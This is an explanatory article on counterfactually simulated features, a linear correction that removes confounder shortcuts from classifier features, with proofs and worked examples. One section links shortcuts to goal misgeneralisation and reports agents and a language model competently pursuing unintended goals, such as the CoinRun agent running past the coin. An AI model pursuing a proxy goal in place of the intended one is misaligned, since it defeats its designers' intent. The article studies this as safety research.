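# Counterfactually simulated features against confounder shortcuts: what is proved for linear models and what fails in deep networks

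## Confounders, shortcuts and misgeneralised goals

Counterfactually simulated features are a statistical correction for machine-learning models trained on misleading data. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) proposed them for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign new inputs to categories. A classifier learns to use whatever in its inputs correlates with the right answer, and some of that may be unrelated to what its designers wanted it to recognise. AI safety researchers worry about a similar failure in systems that act, which can learn to pursue something other than their intended goal because both earned the same reward in training. If the two failures have a common cause, a correction for the first might also work on the second.

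### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network trains on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It then misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

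In a second paper, *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) gives figures for this example. In the training pictures, 99% of the cows are on pasture and 99% of the camels are in desert, but in the test pictures only 80% of each are. A network that went by landscape alone would be right 99% of the time in training, 80% in testing, and 50% on a set with each animal split evenly between the two landscapes.

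The example is based on real images. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, labelled three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach picture, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are weak evidence, so the paper's tests on images from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, are more useful. A network of that period misclassified 19% of animal images from cameras it had trained on and 41% from cameras at new locations. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so the new surroundings probably caused the extra errors, although lighting and camera type changed along with the background.

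A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows what goes wrong. Y is the animal, the label that the classifier should predict. C is the landscape, and X is the features from which the classifier predicts, which are initially the pixels. One arrow runs from Y to X, because a cow in front of the lens changes the pixels, and another runs from C to X, because grass changes them too. Chaibub Neto draws no arrow between Y and C. A further variable, S, links them. It represents whether a picture entered the collection, and both Y and C have arrows into it.

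Selection bias occurs when the way examples enter a dataset creates or distorts an association between variables. Suppose that cows and camels were equally common on grass and on sand, but a collector kept only photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Within that collection, the landscape would predict the animal, though neither affects the other. Chaibub Neto gives a less artificial example. In one database, the cows come from organic farms in France and the camels from the Middle East, so background colour and animal are closely associated. In another, the association is weaker because the cows come from semi-arid African grassland, which turns beige in the dry season, and the camels come from the Sahara.

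The landscape in this diagram is a confounder, a variable associated with the label that also affects the features. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) noted in *On the definition of a confounder* that statisticians had a clear formal definition of confounding but no agreed definition of a confounder. The traditional definition, a variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome, includes some variables that add bias when adjusted for. Chaibub Neto uses a graphical definition from Judea Pearl, in which C confounds X and Y if an open path (one along which association can pass) leads from C to X without going through Y, and another leads from C to Y without going through X. Landscape meets this definition because it has a direct path to the pixels and a path to the animal through selection, even though it does not cause the animal.

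### Predicting causes from effects

The direction of the arrow in the diagram also matters for the method. It runs from the label to the features, while the model predicts the label from the features. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, introduced the term "anticausal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effects. In their example, a person intends to write a 7 and moves their hand to produce an image, and a program must recover the intended 7 from that image. Diagnosis also infers a cause from its effects. In Chaibub Neto's medical example, Y is the severity of a disease, X is a symptom and C is the patient's age, which also affects the symptom.

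Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out that the mechanism by which a cause Y produces its effect X, P(X | Y), usually stays the same when the cause becomes more or less common, but the reverse probability, P(Y | X), does not. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If half the population is ill, someone with the symptom has an 89% chance of being ill; if a tenth is, the chance is 47%. A rule learned in the first population would therefore overestimate the chance of illness in the second, even though the disease produces the symptom at the same rate in both.

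A confounder is a second cause of the features, alongside the label. In an association shift, the joint distribution of confounder and label, P(C, Y), changes between training and use, while P(X | C, Y), which describes how the two together produce the features, stays the same. Moving from the French database to the African one is such a shift. Chaibub Neto limits the method to association shifts. This excludes, for example, a new camera that renders grass in a different tone, because it would change P(X | C, Y), and a correction estimated with the old camera might not work.

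### Shortcuts and intended features

The landscape rule is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using it for decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. They contrast shortcuts with rules based on the intended feature, the property of the input that the designers want the prediction to depend on. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners, so the network could separate them equally well by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

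Nothing in those training images indicated that shape was the intended feature. An ordinary test on held-out images from the same source could not have exposed the mistake either, which is why shortcuts are so often discovered only when a network is in use.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that shortcut features still have no settled formal definition. The sense relevant to Chaibub Neto's method is narrower than that of Geirhos and colleagues. In this sense, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the label in training through the confounder and fails when the association between confounder and label changes. This excludes some well-known failures. For example, Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant. These networks rely on the wrong property, but texture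 belongs to the animal itself, so there is no separate variable, such as landscape, whose influence one could subtract.

### Covariance, regression and the last layers of a network

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, we subtract each quantity's average from its value in each example, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all examples. The covariance is positive if the quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If it is zero, they have no straight-line relationship, but they may still have a curved one.

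In the medical example, severity, symptom and age are each scaled to have variance 1. If a unit of severity raises the symptom by 0.5, a unit of age raises it by 0.4, and age and severity have a covariance of 0.5, then the covariance between symptom and severity is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Of this, 0.5 comes from the disease and 0.2 from sicker patients tending to be older. If sicker patients tended to be younger instead, with a covariance of −0.5, the total would drop to 0.3, even though the disease and ageing would still affect the body in the same way.

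Linear regression can pull the two contributions apart. It approximates one quantity by a constant plus a weighted sum of others, here

X ≈ μ + β_Y Y + β_C C,

and chooses the constant μ and the weights, or coefficients, that make the squared errors as small as possible in total. The leftover errors are the residuals. The coefficient β_C estimates how much the symptom changes with age among patients whose disease is equally severe, which in the example is 0.4. It matters what goes into the sum. A regression on age alone would give 0.65, because age would take the credit for some of the disease's work. It matters too that the data contain exceptions. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, Y and C would carry the same information and no regression could divide the effect between them. Chaibub Neto's correction rests on coefficients of this kind, which supply the amount to subtract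 from each feature.

Raw pixels are poorly suited to the linear correction, because the effect of a cow or a pasture on them is not even roughly linear. A deep network passes the image through a series of layers, each a set of numbers computed from the previous set. The values in the last hidden layer are the learned features. The output layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each class and turns the sums into probabilities with a function called softmax. This step amounts to logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for categories. Chaibub Neto therefore takes the learned features as X and applies the linear correction to them, without retraining the network.

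### From wrong rules to wrong goals

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent can stop doing anything sensible, or it can competently pursue an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and generally ran past the coin to the end.

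The reward was correct throughout, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made correct feedback part of the definition of goal misgeneralisation and extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They gave a large language model ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns each, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Their definition requires that the system could carry out the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour fits some other goal, but not that the system represents a goal internally.

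Ambiguity in training is enough to make goal misgeneralisation possible. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider two objectives that call for the same best behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour elsewhere. They prove that a training method with no preference among agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that pursues the wrong objective. This is the star-and-moon problem with goals in place of rules, and the lemma does not establish how often it happens. The ambiguity does not have to be complete. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, an agent can get all of them wrong and still score close to the maximum, just as a classifier that relies on landscape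 can misclassify the 1% of cows that are not on grass and still score well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as similar to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function rather than a policy (a rule for choosing actions). This matters in practice because an agent with a wrong goal uses all its skill to pursue it, whereas a classifier with a shortcut gives wrong answers.

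### The hypothesis and its three parts

Langosco and colleagues consider a proxy necessary for goal misgeneralisation, among other conditions. A proxy is an objective that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. If an agent learns an unintended goal because a proxy was associated with success in training, removing that association from the features might stop the agent from learning that goal. Designers can also change the training situations to weaken the association, for example by putting the coin in different places. Chaibub Neto's approach would leave those situations as they are and change the features the system uses to make predictions.

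Removing one proxy does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal, since it might settle on the next most salient proxy instead. Langosco and colleagues stress that their conditions for goal misgeneralisation are not sufficient, and that much depends on which goals are easy to learn with a given network and training method. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) supports this with results from over 100 training pipelines in which agents learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Shape tended to influence the agents' later choices more than colour did, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target.

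The hypothesis also contains three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One is that the confounder's influence can be removed. The natural check is to compare examples with the same label. If predictions for cows still vary with the landscape behind them, some influence remains. This leftover information is called within-class dependence.

Chaibub Neto's correction also assumes that the intended feature remains after the confounder is subtracted. If the features encode only the landscape, subtracting it leaves noise, and the classifier can only guess at random. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data, layer by layer, and finds that shallow layers contribute to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly by forgetting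 the core one. The correction operates on the deepest hidden layer, where the core feature may already be lost.

The remaining assumption is that somebody knows what the confounder is. Chaibub Neto's method does not require a complete causal diagram, but the user must specify which variables are confounders and supply their values for every example, both in training and in use. For photographs of cows, this means recording the landscape. For an agent in a complicated environment, it may be the hardest requirement to meet, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed their remedy on the assumption that nobody knows the proxy goal beforehand.

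## How counterfactual features are computed

The correction begins with the regression of features on label and confounder. Chaibub Neto fits it to the training data, once for each feature:

X = μ + β_Y Y + β_C C + W

Here W stands for the residual. Subtracting the confounder's term gives the counterfactual feature:

X* = X − β_C C = μ + β_Y Y + W

The label's term stays in X* because the classifier needs it. Chaibub Neto then trains an ordinary classifier to predict Y from X*.

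In the medical example, β_Y was 0.5 and β_C was 0.4. Suppose a patient's severity is 1, age 1.5 and symptom 1.3, all in standard deviations above the average. Severity and age account for 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 of the symptom, which leaves a residual of 0.2. Subtracting the 0.6 due to age from the symptom's 1.3 gives X* = 0.7.

We cannot rerun the regression for a new patient, because it needs the severity we are trying to predict. Chaibub Neto instead does the subtraction with the β_C from training, which doesn't require severity. A new patient one standard deviation younger than average with a symptom of 0.3 gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The classifier therefore treats this patient and the older one alike, though their raw symptoms are far apart.

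If only the training data were corrected, a model trained on X* with weight w would receive the raw symptom at test time and compute w(X* + 0.4C), so its predictions would still rise with age among equally ill patients. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020) call this training-only correction the "poor man's" version of the method in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*.

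### In what sense the features are counterfactual

A structural causal model gives every variable an equation in terms of its direct causes and a noise term. Pearl's procedure for answering "what if" questions with such a model has three steps. Abduction infers the noise from what actually happened, action alters the model, and prediction recomputes the outcome from the altered model and the same noise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual by this procedure.

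Chaibub Neto keeps the abduction and prediction steps but changes the action step. For the older patient, abduction gives the residual of 0.2, and prediction gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. In the standard procedure, which *Transporting the Past* (2026) sets out formally, the action step replaces a variable's equation with a constant. Pearl writes this as do(C = c), and here it would mean giving the patient a different age. Chaibub Neto instead leaves the patient's age alone and deletes age from the equation for the symptom. He describes the result as a world with different laws, rather than one in which somebody acted differently.

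The distinction matters when the confounder also causes the label. Suppose each unit of age adds 0.5 to severity, and this effect explains the whole association between the two. Age then accounts for 0.75 of the older patient's severity, and other causes account for the remaining 0.25. Setting age to the average would cut severity to 0.25 and the symptom to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.325. This symptom value fits a milder case of the disease, not the recorded label of 1. Over all patients, the covariance between symptom and severity would be 0.375 instead of the 0.5 that the disease contributes.

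Chaibub Neto therefore requires an intervention to leave Y unchanged. In the diagram for the photographs, where landscape does not cause the animal, do(C = c) would also meet this requirement, and the features it produces would differ from his only by a constant.

Counterfactual answers depend heavily on the form of the equation. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that two models can share a causal diagram and behave identically under interventions but imply different counterfactuals. Here the answer follows from the assumption that age adds the same amount to the symptom at every level of severity. If ageing made the symptom worse mainly in the severely ill, the right amount to subtract would depend on severity, which is unknown for a new patient.

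### Why a complete causal diagram is unnecessary

An earlier method, described in *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018), requires more causal knowledge than Chaibub Neto's. The paper considers a hospital that screens for meningitis, which lowers blood pressure. Beta blockers lower it too. Smoking, which the hospital has not recorded, raises the risk of meningitis and also leads to heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. Because prescribing habits vary between hospitals, so does the association between the drug and meningitis. The method searches a full causal diagram for unstable paths of this kind and, where it can, replaces the affected variable with an adjusted one, such as the patient's blood pressure had they not taken the drug. In this example, a user of Chaibub Neto's method would only have to name beta blockers as the confounder.

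He can do without the rest of the diagram because linear equations can be rewritten. Suppose that the first symptom causes a second:

X₁ = 0.5Y + 0.4C + U₁

X₂ = 0.5X₁ + U₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

X₂ = 0.25Y + 0.2C + (0.5U₁ + U₂).

A regression of X₂ on the label and the confounder therefore gives a coefficient of 0.2 for age, which includes age's effect through X₁. The user does not need to know that one symptom causes the other. That link makes the residuals correlated with each other, but the coefficients remain correct. Chaibub Neto shows that the same rewriting works for any linear model without causal loops, including models with causal relations among the confounders.

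The arithmetic is also the same for confounders and mediators. A mediator is a variable that is affected by the label and in turn affects the features. For example, sicker patients may receive more medication, which then changes the symptom. The regression measures how the symptom varies with medication among equally ill patients, regardless of whether illness led to the medication or the medication led to illness. In Chaibub Neto's experiment with coloured digits, colour is strictly speaking a mediator, because he assigned it according to the label.

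The user therefore has to decide which associations are unwanted. Subtracting the effect of medication, a mediator, also removes the part of the disease's effect that passes through it. That may be sensible if prescribing differs between hospitals, but it discards useful information if prescribing is the same. If the user leaves medication out of the regression, β_Y estimates the total effect of the disease, including the part that passes through medication.

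### The version for deep networks

For images, the features X are the learned features in the last hidden layer. Chaibub Neto's procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network on the confounded images in the usual way.
2. Pass each training image through the network and record its learned features.
3. Regress each learned feature on label and confounder, and subtract the confounder's term.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the corrected features, and use it in place of the original output layer.
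5. For a new image, compute the learned features with the same network, subtract β_C C using the training coefficients, and apply the new output layer.

He tried this on a small network with 16 units in its last hidden layer, so the correction for one confounder consisted of 16 numbers. If landscape is coded as 1 for grass and 0 for sand, the correction shifts the features of all grass pictures by the same 16 amounts and leaves those of sand pictures unchanged.

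The method does not retrain the layers below the output layer, so it takes little compute and can be applied to a network that somebody else trained. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used features that a leading team in a Parkinson's disease competition had learned from accelerometer recordings, and treated age as the confounder. They tested classifiers on data in which the association between age and disease was the reverse of that in the training data. Performance dropped considerably less with the full correction than with methods that adjusted only the training data.

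The disadvantage is that the lower layers still compute the features that were useful on the confounded images, which may not include the intended one. *BiasFlow* (2026) raises a similar concern about refitting the output layer on balanced data, which is that the layers below can still encode the unwanted attribute even when predictions become more robust.

The same regression can instead operate inside the network during training. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, built it into a layer that regresses its inputs on the confounder and the label, subtracts the confounder's term and passes on the rest. The layers below then learn with the correction in place. Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, update the coefficients as new data arrive and can apply the correction at several layers. They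 count Chaibub Neto's work among approaches that remove confounder effects only partially and from a single layer, but they cite earlier papers for this and do not include his method in their own comparison on synthetic data.

### What the user must have

The subtraction requires a value of C even when the trained model is in use, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues expect the method to be most helpful in diagnosis, where clinics are likely to record age and sex anyway. If nobody has recorded the confounder, an off-the-shelf model might extract it, as Lu and colleagues suggest, but that model's mistakes would carry over into the correction. For example, if it labeled a picture of grass as "sand", the corrected features would still contain the landscape's full contribution.

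The user must also have measured all the confounders. Suppose the cow pictures came from one camera and the camel pictures mostly from another, and nobody recorded which. Even with more data, the regression would attribute much of the camera's effect to the animal, and that effect would stay in X*. Chaibub Neto acknowledges that when a confounder is unobserved, the method cannot identify the label's effect and the predictions remain confounded.

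The training set must also contain exceptions to the association. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that many remedies for shortcuts implicitly rely on such examples. The regression can run with only a few exceptions, but its estimates may be poor. For example, if 99% of cows stand on grass and 99% of camels on sand, with equal numbers of each animal, the correlation between label and landscape is 0.98. The standard error of β_C is then about five times what it would be in a training set of the same size with no association.

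The mechanism P(X | C, Y) must also stay the same between training and use. For a deep network, it is enough that the label and confounder produce the pixels in the same way, because the fixed network then turns those pixels into features in the same way. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, argues that this assumption is often realistic in diagnosis. Datasets commonly contain too many severe cases of one sex, for instance, but P(X | C, Y) would change only if the disease produced different symptoms in the new population.

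Finally, the regression has to fit the data. Where a straight line is inadequate, Chaibub Neto uses an additive model, which fits a curve for each variable and adds them. He also recommends checking that the partial correlation between the predictions and the confounder, given the label, is close to zero. This test is linear, so it can miss a curved relationship between them within each class.

### Residualisation and rebalancing

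Residualisation regresses each feature on the confounder alone and keeps the residuals. Chaibub Neto describes it as perhaps the most common adjustment in brain imaging. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, for example, treats the subjects' sex and recruitment site as confounders and calls removing their influence from the brain features "confound regression".

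Residualisation, like Chaibub Neto's method, subtracts a multiple of C from each feature, but leaving out the label changes the multiple. In the medical example it is 0.65 instead of 0.4, so the older patient's symptom becomes 1.3 − 0.65 × 1.5 = 0.325. If age causes the disease, setting the patient's age to the average gives the same result. Residualisation removes everything in the symptom that age predicts, including the part caused by older patients being sicker. A few lines of algebra prove that this weakens the feature's covariance with the label.

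Counterfactual features still have a linear association with age, unlike residualised features, because they reflect severity, which is associated with age. Among equally ill patients, however, counterfactual features should have no association with age.

Rebalancing leaves the features alone and changes the mix of training examples so that label and confounder become independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the balanced distribution Q as

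Q(X, Y, C) = P(X, Y, C) × P(Y)P(C) / P(Y, C).

One can approximate it by discarding examples from common combinations, repeating examples from rare ones, or reweighting examples. In a dataset of 1,000 cow pictures and 1,000 camel pictures, with 99% of each animal in its usual landscape, this formula gives a cow on grass a weight of about 0.5 and a cow on sand a weight of 50. Discarding examples until all four combinations are equally common would leave 40 of the 2,000 pictures. *Confounds in neuroimaging* notes that matching men and women on strength would likewise discard much of the data from the strongest and weakest people.

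Rebalancing breaks the link between label and confounder in the training data, while Chaibub Neto's correction removes the confounder's influence on the features. A rebalanced classifier does not need the confounder's value after deployment, and the whole network can be trained on the balanced data. If the user knows how common each combination of label and confounder will be in deployment, they can also match the training data to that mix.

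Chaibub Neto objects that the features of new examples still depend on the confounder, so performance can still change when the confounder's association with the label changes. This is unavoidable in his simplest model, where the label and confounder both affect a single feature, but not when they affect separate parts of the input. Schrouff and colleagues added red or blue noise to the top of digit images and trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. When colour and label were strongly associated in training, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of colour and label was 38%. Training on balanced data raised it to 84%, and the colour was no longer detectable in the network's penultimate layer.

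Balancing failed when the label and confounder jointly determined the noise colour, with the confounder changing the colour for only one of the two classes. Accuracy was zero in the worst combination of label and confounder. Subtracting a fixed amount would not suit this case either, because the confounder's effect on the colour depends on the label.

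## What is proved for linear models

Chaibub Neto's proofs cover models in which every feature is a weighted sum of the label, the confounder and noise, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. In these models, variances and covariances determine the best weights and the expected squared error. The proofs therefore rely on little more than the rule that the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances.

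### Splitting the covariance

If we measure every variable from its own average, the constant drops out of the regression:

X = β_Y Y + β_C C + W

Taking the covariance of each side with Y gives

Cov(X, Y) = β_Y Var(Y) + β_C Cov(C, Y) + Cov(W, Y).

The last term is zero. Least squares always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression, because if W still tended to rise with Y, a slightly larger β_Y would make the errors smaller. For a label with a variance of 1, this leaves

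Cov(X, Y) = β_Y + β_C Cov(C, Y).

The first term is the direct effect of the label on the feature. The second is the contribution of the confounded path, which runs from the feature back to the confounder and then to the label. In the medical example, the two terms are 0.5 and 0.2. If there are several confounders, each adds a term like the second.

The counterfactual feature is X* = β_Y Y + W, so the same calculation gives

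Cov(X*, Y) = β_Y.

Chaibub Neto proves this for any number of features and confounders. The result does not contain Cov(C, Y), so it stays the same if the association between confounder and label weakens or reverses.

The correction sometimes makes a feature more predictive. When sicker patients tend to be younger, age hides part of the disease's effect, and subtracting the effect of age raises the covariance from 0.3 to 0.5.

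### What residualisation discards

Suppose that label and confounder both have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is r. Regressing the feature on the confounder alone then gives a coefficient of Cov(X, C) = β_C + rβ_Y, so the residualised feature is

X_r = X − (β_C + rβ_Y)C = β_Y(Y − rC) + W.

The expression in brackets is the part of the label that a linear regression on the confounder cannot predict. Its covariance with Y is 1 − r², so

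Cov(X_r, Y) = β_Y(1 − r²).

In the medical example, the correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the direct effect. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64%, and the correlation of 0.98 between animal and landscape would remove 96%. With several confounders, r² is the share of the label's variance that they jointly explain. Chaibub Neto proves the result for correlated confounders by replacing them with uncorrelated combinations, which leaves both kinds of adjusted feature unchanged.

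Since 1 − r² lies between 0 and 1, a residualised feature never has a stronger covariance with the label than the counterfactual feature. It loses the part of the label's effect that the confounder can predict. Residualising also subtracts too much at any given level of illness, so among equally ill patients, the residualised symptom falls by 0.25 for each unit of age.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result that does not assume linear effects. They model the relationship in the other direction, with the label as the sum of an effect of the image and an effect of the confounder. Any prediction that is uncorrelated with every function of the confounder then misses the part of the image's effect that the confounder can predict. For example, if age changes the brain and those changes raise the risk of a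 disease, such a prediction leaves out the part of that added risk that age can predict. Regressing the confounder out of a finished model's predictions can also leave some bias, because the model has already learned to use parts of the image as a stand-in for the confounder.

Pfeuffer and colleagues cite Chaibub Neto's paper on residualisation as an example of erasing linear information about a confounder. Their objection applies to residualisation but not to the counterfactual features he recommends instead, which still have a covariance of rβ_Y with the confounder.

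An extreme test of residualisation uses the label itself as the confounder. The correlation r is then 1, so the formula gives the residualised feature zero covariance with the label. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, ran this test on ten public datasets. After residualisation, logistic regression predicted worse, as expected, but decision trees, which classify by a series of threshold tests, predicted better on eight of the ten.

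One of these datasets is used to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. Residualisation raised a small decision tree's score on it from 0.75 to 0.98, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. When Hamdan and colleagues first shuffled the features to remove any information about the customers, the score still rose from 0.48 to 0.99, because residualisation had encoded the label in tiny differences between feature values. Zero covariance rules out only linear relationships, so the comparison between the two adjustments holds for linear learners but not for learners in general.

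### How the error responds to a shift

Suppose a linear model predicts the label as wX, with a weight w that it learned in training. Its expected squared error in use is

E[(Y − wX)²] = Var(Y) + w² Var(X) − 2w Cov(X, Y),

where the variances and the covariance are those of the new data. Write σ² for the variance of the noise W. Substituting the equation for X gives

(1 − wβ_Y)² Var(Y) + w²σ² + w²β_C² Var(C) − 2w(1 − wβ_Y)β_C Cov(C, Y).

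The last term changes with the association between confounder and label, so a model that predicted well in training can fail in use without any change in how the features arise. If the model receives X* instead, both terms that contain C disappear:

E[(Y − wX*)²] = (1 − wβ_Y)² Var(Y) + w²σ²

This is a slightly more compact form of the stability result in Chaibub Neto. It relies on β_Y, β_C and σ² being the same in training and in use.

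The error still depends on Var(Y). Some dependence is unavoidable, because even a model that always predicts the average label has an error of Var(Y). For a label coded as 0 or 1, this variance changes when the class proportions change. A change in the average label also adds to the error, because the model measures everything relative to the training averages. The correction therefore protects against a change in how common the confounder is within each class, but not against a change in how common the classes are.

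The longer formula still applies if the user corrects only the training data, because that correction changes w but does not remove the Cov(C, Y) term.

With several features, the confounder's total weight in the prediction is w₁β_C1 + w₂β_C2 + …, where wᵢ is the model's weight on feature i and β_Ci is the confounder's effect on that feature. Adjusting only the training data can make this total zero when the label and confounder affect separate features with unrelated noise, because the model then gives zero weight to the features that respond only to the confounder.

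### A worked example

In this example, the label and the confounder each have a variance of 1, and a one-unit increase in either raises the feature by 0.5. The noise has a variance of 0.1. The covariance between the label and the confounder is 0.8 in training and −0.8 in use.

In training, the raw feature has a variance of

0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1

and a covariance with the label of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The best weight is the covariance divided by the variance, which is 0.9, and the error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. After the reversal, the variance is 0.2 and the covariance 0.1. The same weight now gives an error of

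1 + 0.81 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.98,

which is hardly better than guessing the average every time.

The counterfactual feature has a variance of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and a covariance with the label of 0.5, regardless of the association. Its weight is 0.5 / 0.35 = 1.43, and its error is 1 − 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.29 before and after the reversal. If Var(Y) rose from 1 to 3, the error would rise to 0.45.

The table adds the other adjustments, along with the case in which label and confounder are unrelated in use.

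| Adjustment | Weight w | Error at Cov(C, Y) = 0.8 | Error at 0 | Error at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Training data rebalanced | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Training features corrected, raw features in use | 1.43 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Counterfactual features throughout | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Residualised, coefficient re-estimated in use | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
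| Residualised, training coefficient kept | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Correcting only the training features is worse here than doing nothing. The weight of 1.43 suits a feature with a variance of 0.35, but at test time the model receives the raw feature, which has a variance of 1 when the association is unchanged. The error is then 0.47 even without a shift, and it rises to 1.12 after the reversal, which is worse than always predicting the average. Rebalancing the training data makes almost no difference, because a model with one feature can only scale it.

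The correction increases error when the association between the confounder and the label stays the same. The error is then 0.19 without adjustment and 0.29 with the counterfactual feature, because the confounder helps to predict the label. In this example, the counterfactual feature does better once the covariance at deployment falls below about 0.61. Chaibub Neto accepts that there is no reason to adjust for a confounder whose influence is stable and helpful. He argues for adjusting because associations produced by selection bias usually change from one population to another.

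Residualisation has an error of 0.83 without a shift, by far the highest in that column. In his stability analysis, Chaibub Neto re-estimates the residualisation coefficient in the new data, and the error then depends on the square of Cov(C, Y). The error therefore stays at 0.83 if the association between C and Y reverses completely, and falls to 0.37 if the association disappears.

If the user keeps the training coefficient instead, the error after the reversal is 0.19, lower than the counterfactual feature's 0.29. Residualisation subtracts too much, so among examples with the same label, predictions fall as the confounder rises. This increases the error in training but reduces it once high values of the confounder occur with low values of the label. The counterfactual feature is therefore not the best choice for every shift, but its advantage is that the user knows its error in advance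 without knowing the shift.

### Theorems, conjectures and assumptions

The ordering of the covariances holds even if the true relationships are not linear, because its proof uses only the fact that least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression, which is true of any data. If the model is wrong, β_Y is only the coefficient of the best linear approximation. To interpret it as the direct effect of the label, the user needs a correct linear model that includes every confounder.

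A stronger covariance with the label does not by itself mean better predictions, because doubling a feature doubles its covariance without adding information. Chaibub Neto therefore also compares the squared errors, assuming no shift between training and use. He proves that counterfactual features do at least as well as residualised ones when there are one or two features. He says the algebra becomes too heavy beyond that, but conjectures that the result holds in general.

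For squared error, a standard identity for inverting matrices does extend his argument to any number of features. Let q measure the strength of the label's effects relative to the noise, which for a single feature is β_Y²/σ². With k = 1 − r², the two errors are

counterfactual: 1 / (1 + q)

residualised: 1 − k²q / (1 + kq).

The second is never smaller than the first. In the worked example, q is 2.5 and k is 0.36, which again gives 0.29 and 0.83. For classification accuracy, the claim remains a conjecture, which Chaibub Neto supports with simulations.

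Removing the confounder's influence completely requires a correct model. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cows on grass and 0 for cows on sand and for all camels, and the four combinations of animal and landscape are equally common. On average, grass raises the feature by 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.5 from every grass picture. Cows on grass now score 0.5 and cows on sand 0, so half of the difference remains. Camels on grass now score −0.5 and camels on sand 0, so the correction has created a dependence on landscape within the camel class, where there was none. Because the differences for cows and camels cancel out, the partial correlation between feature and landscape, given the animal, is exactly zero, and a linear check would not detect either dependence.

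The theorems also describe the limit of infinite training data. With finite data, the estimate of β_C becomes less precise as the correlation strengthens, because its sampling variance is proportional to 1 / (1 − r²). Pfeuffer and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for their own model. Under that bound, when the image and confounder are closely related, the error in the estimated effect of the image can be large even if the prediction error is small.

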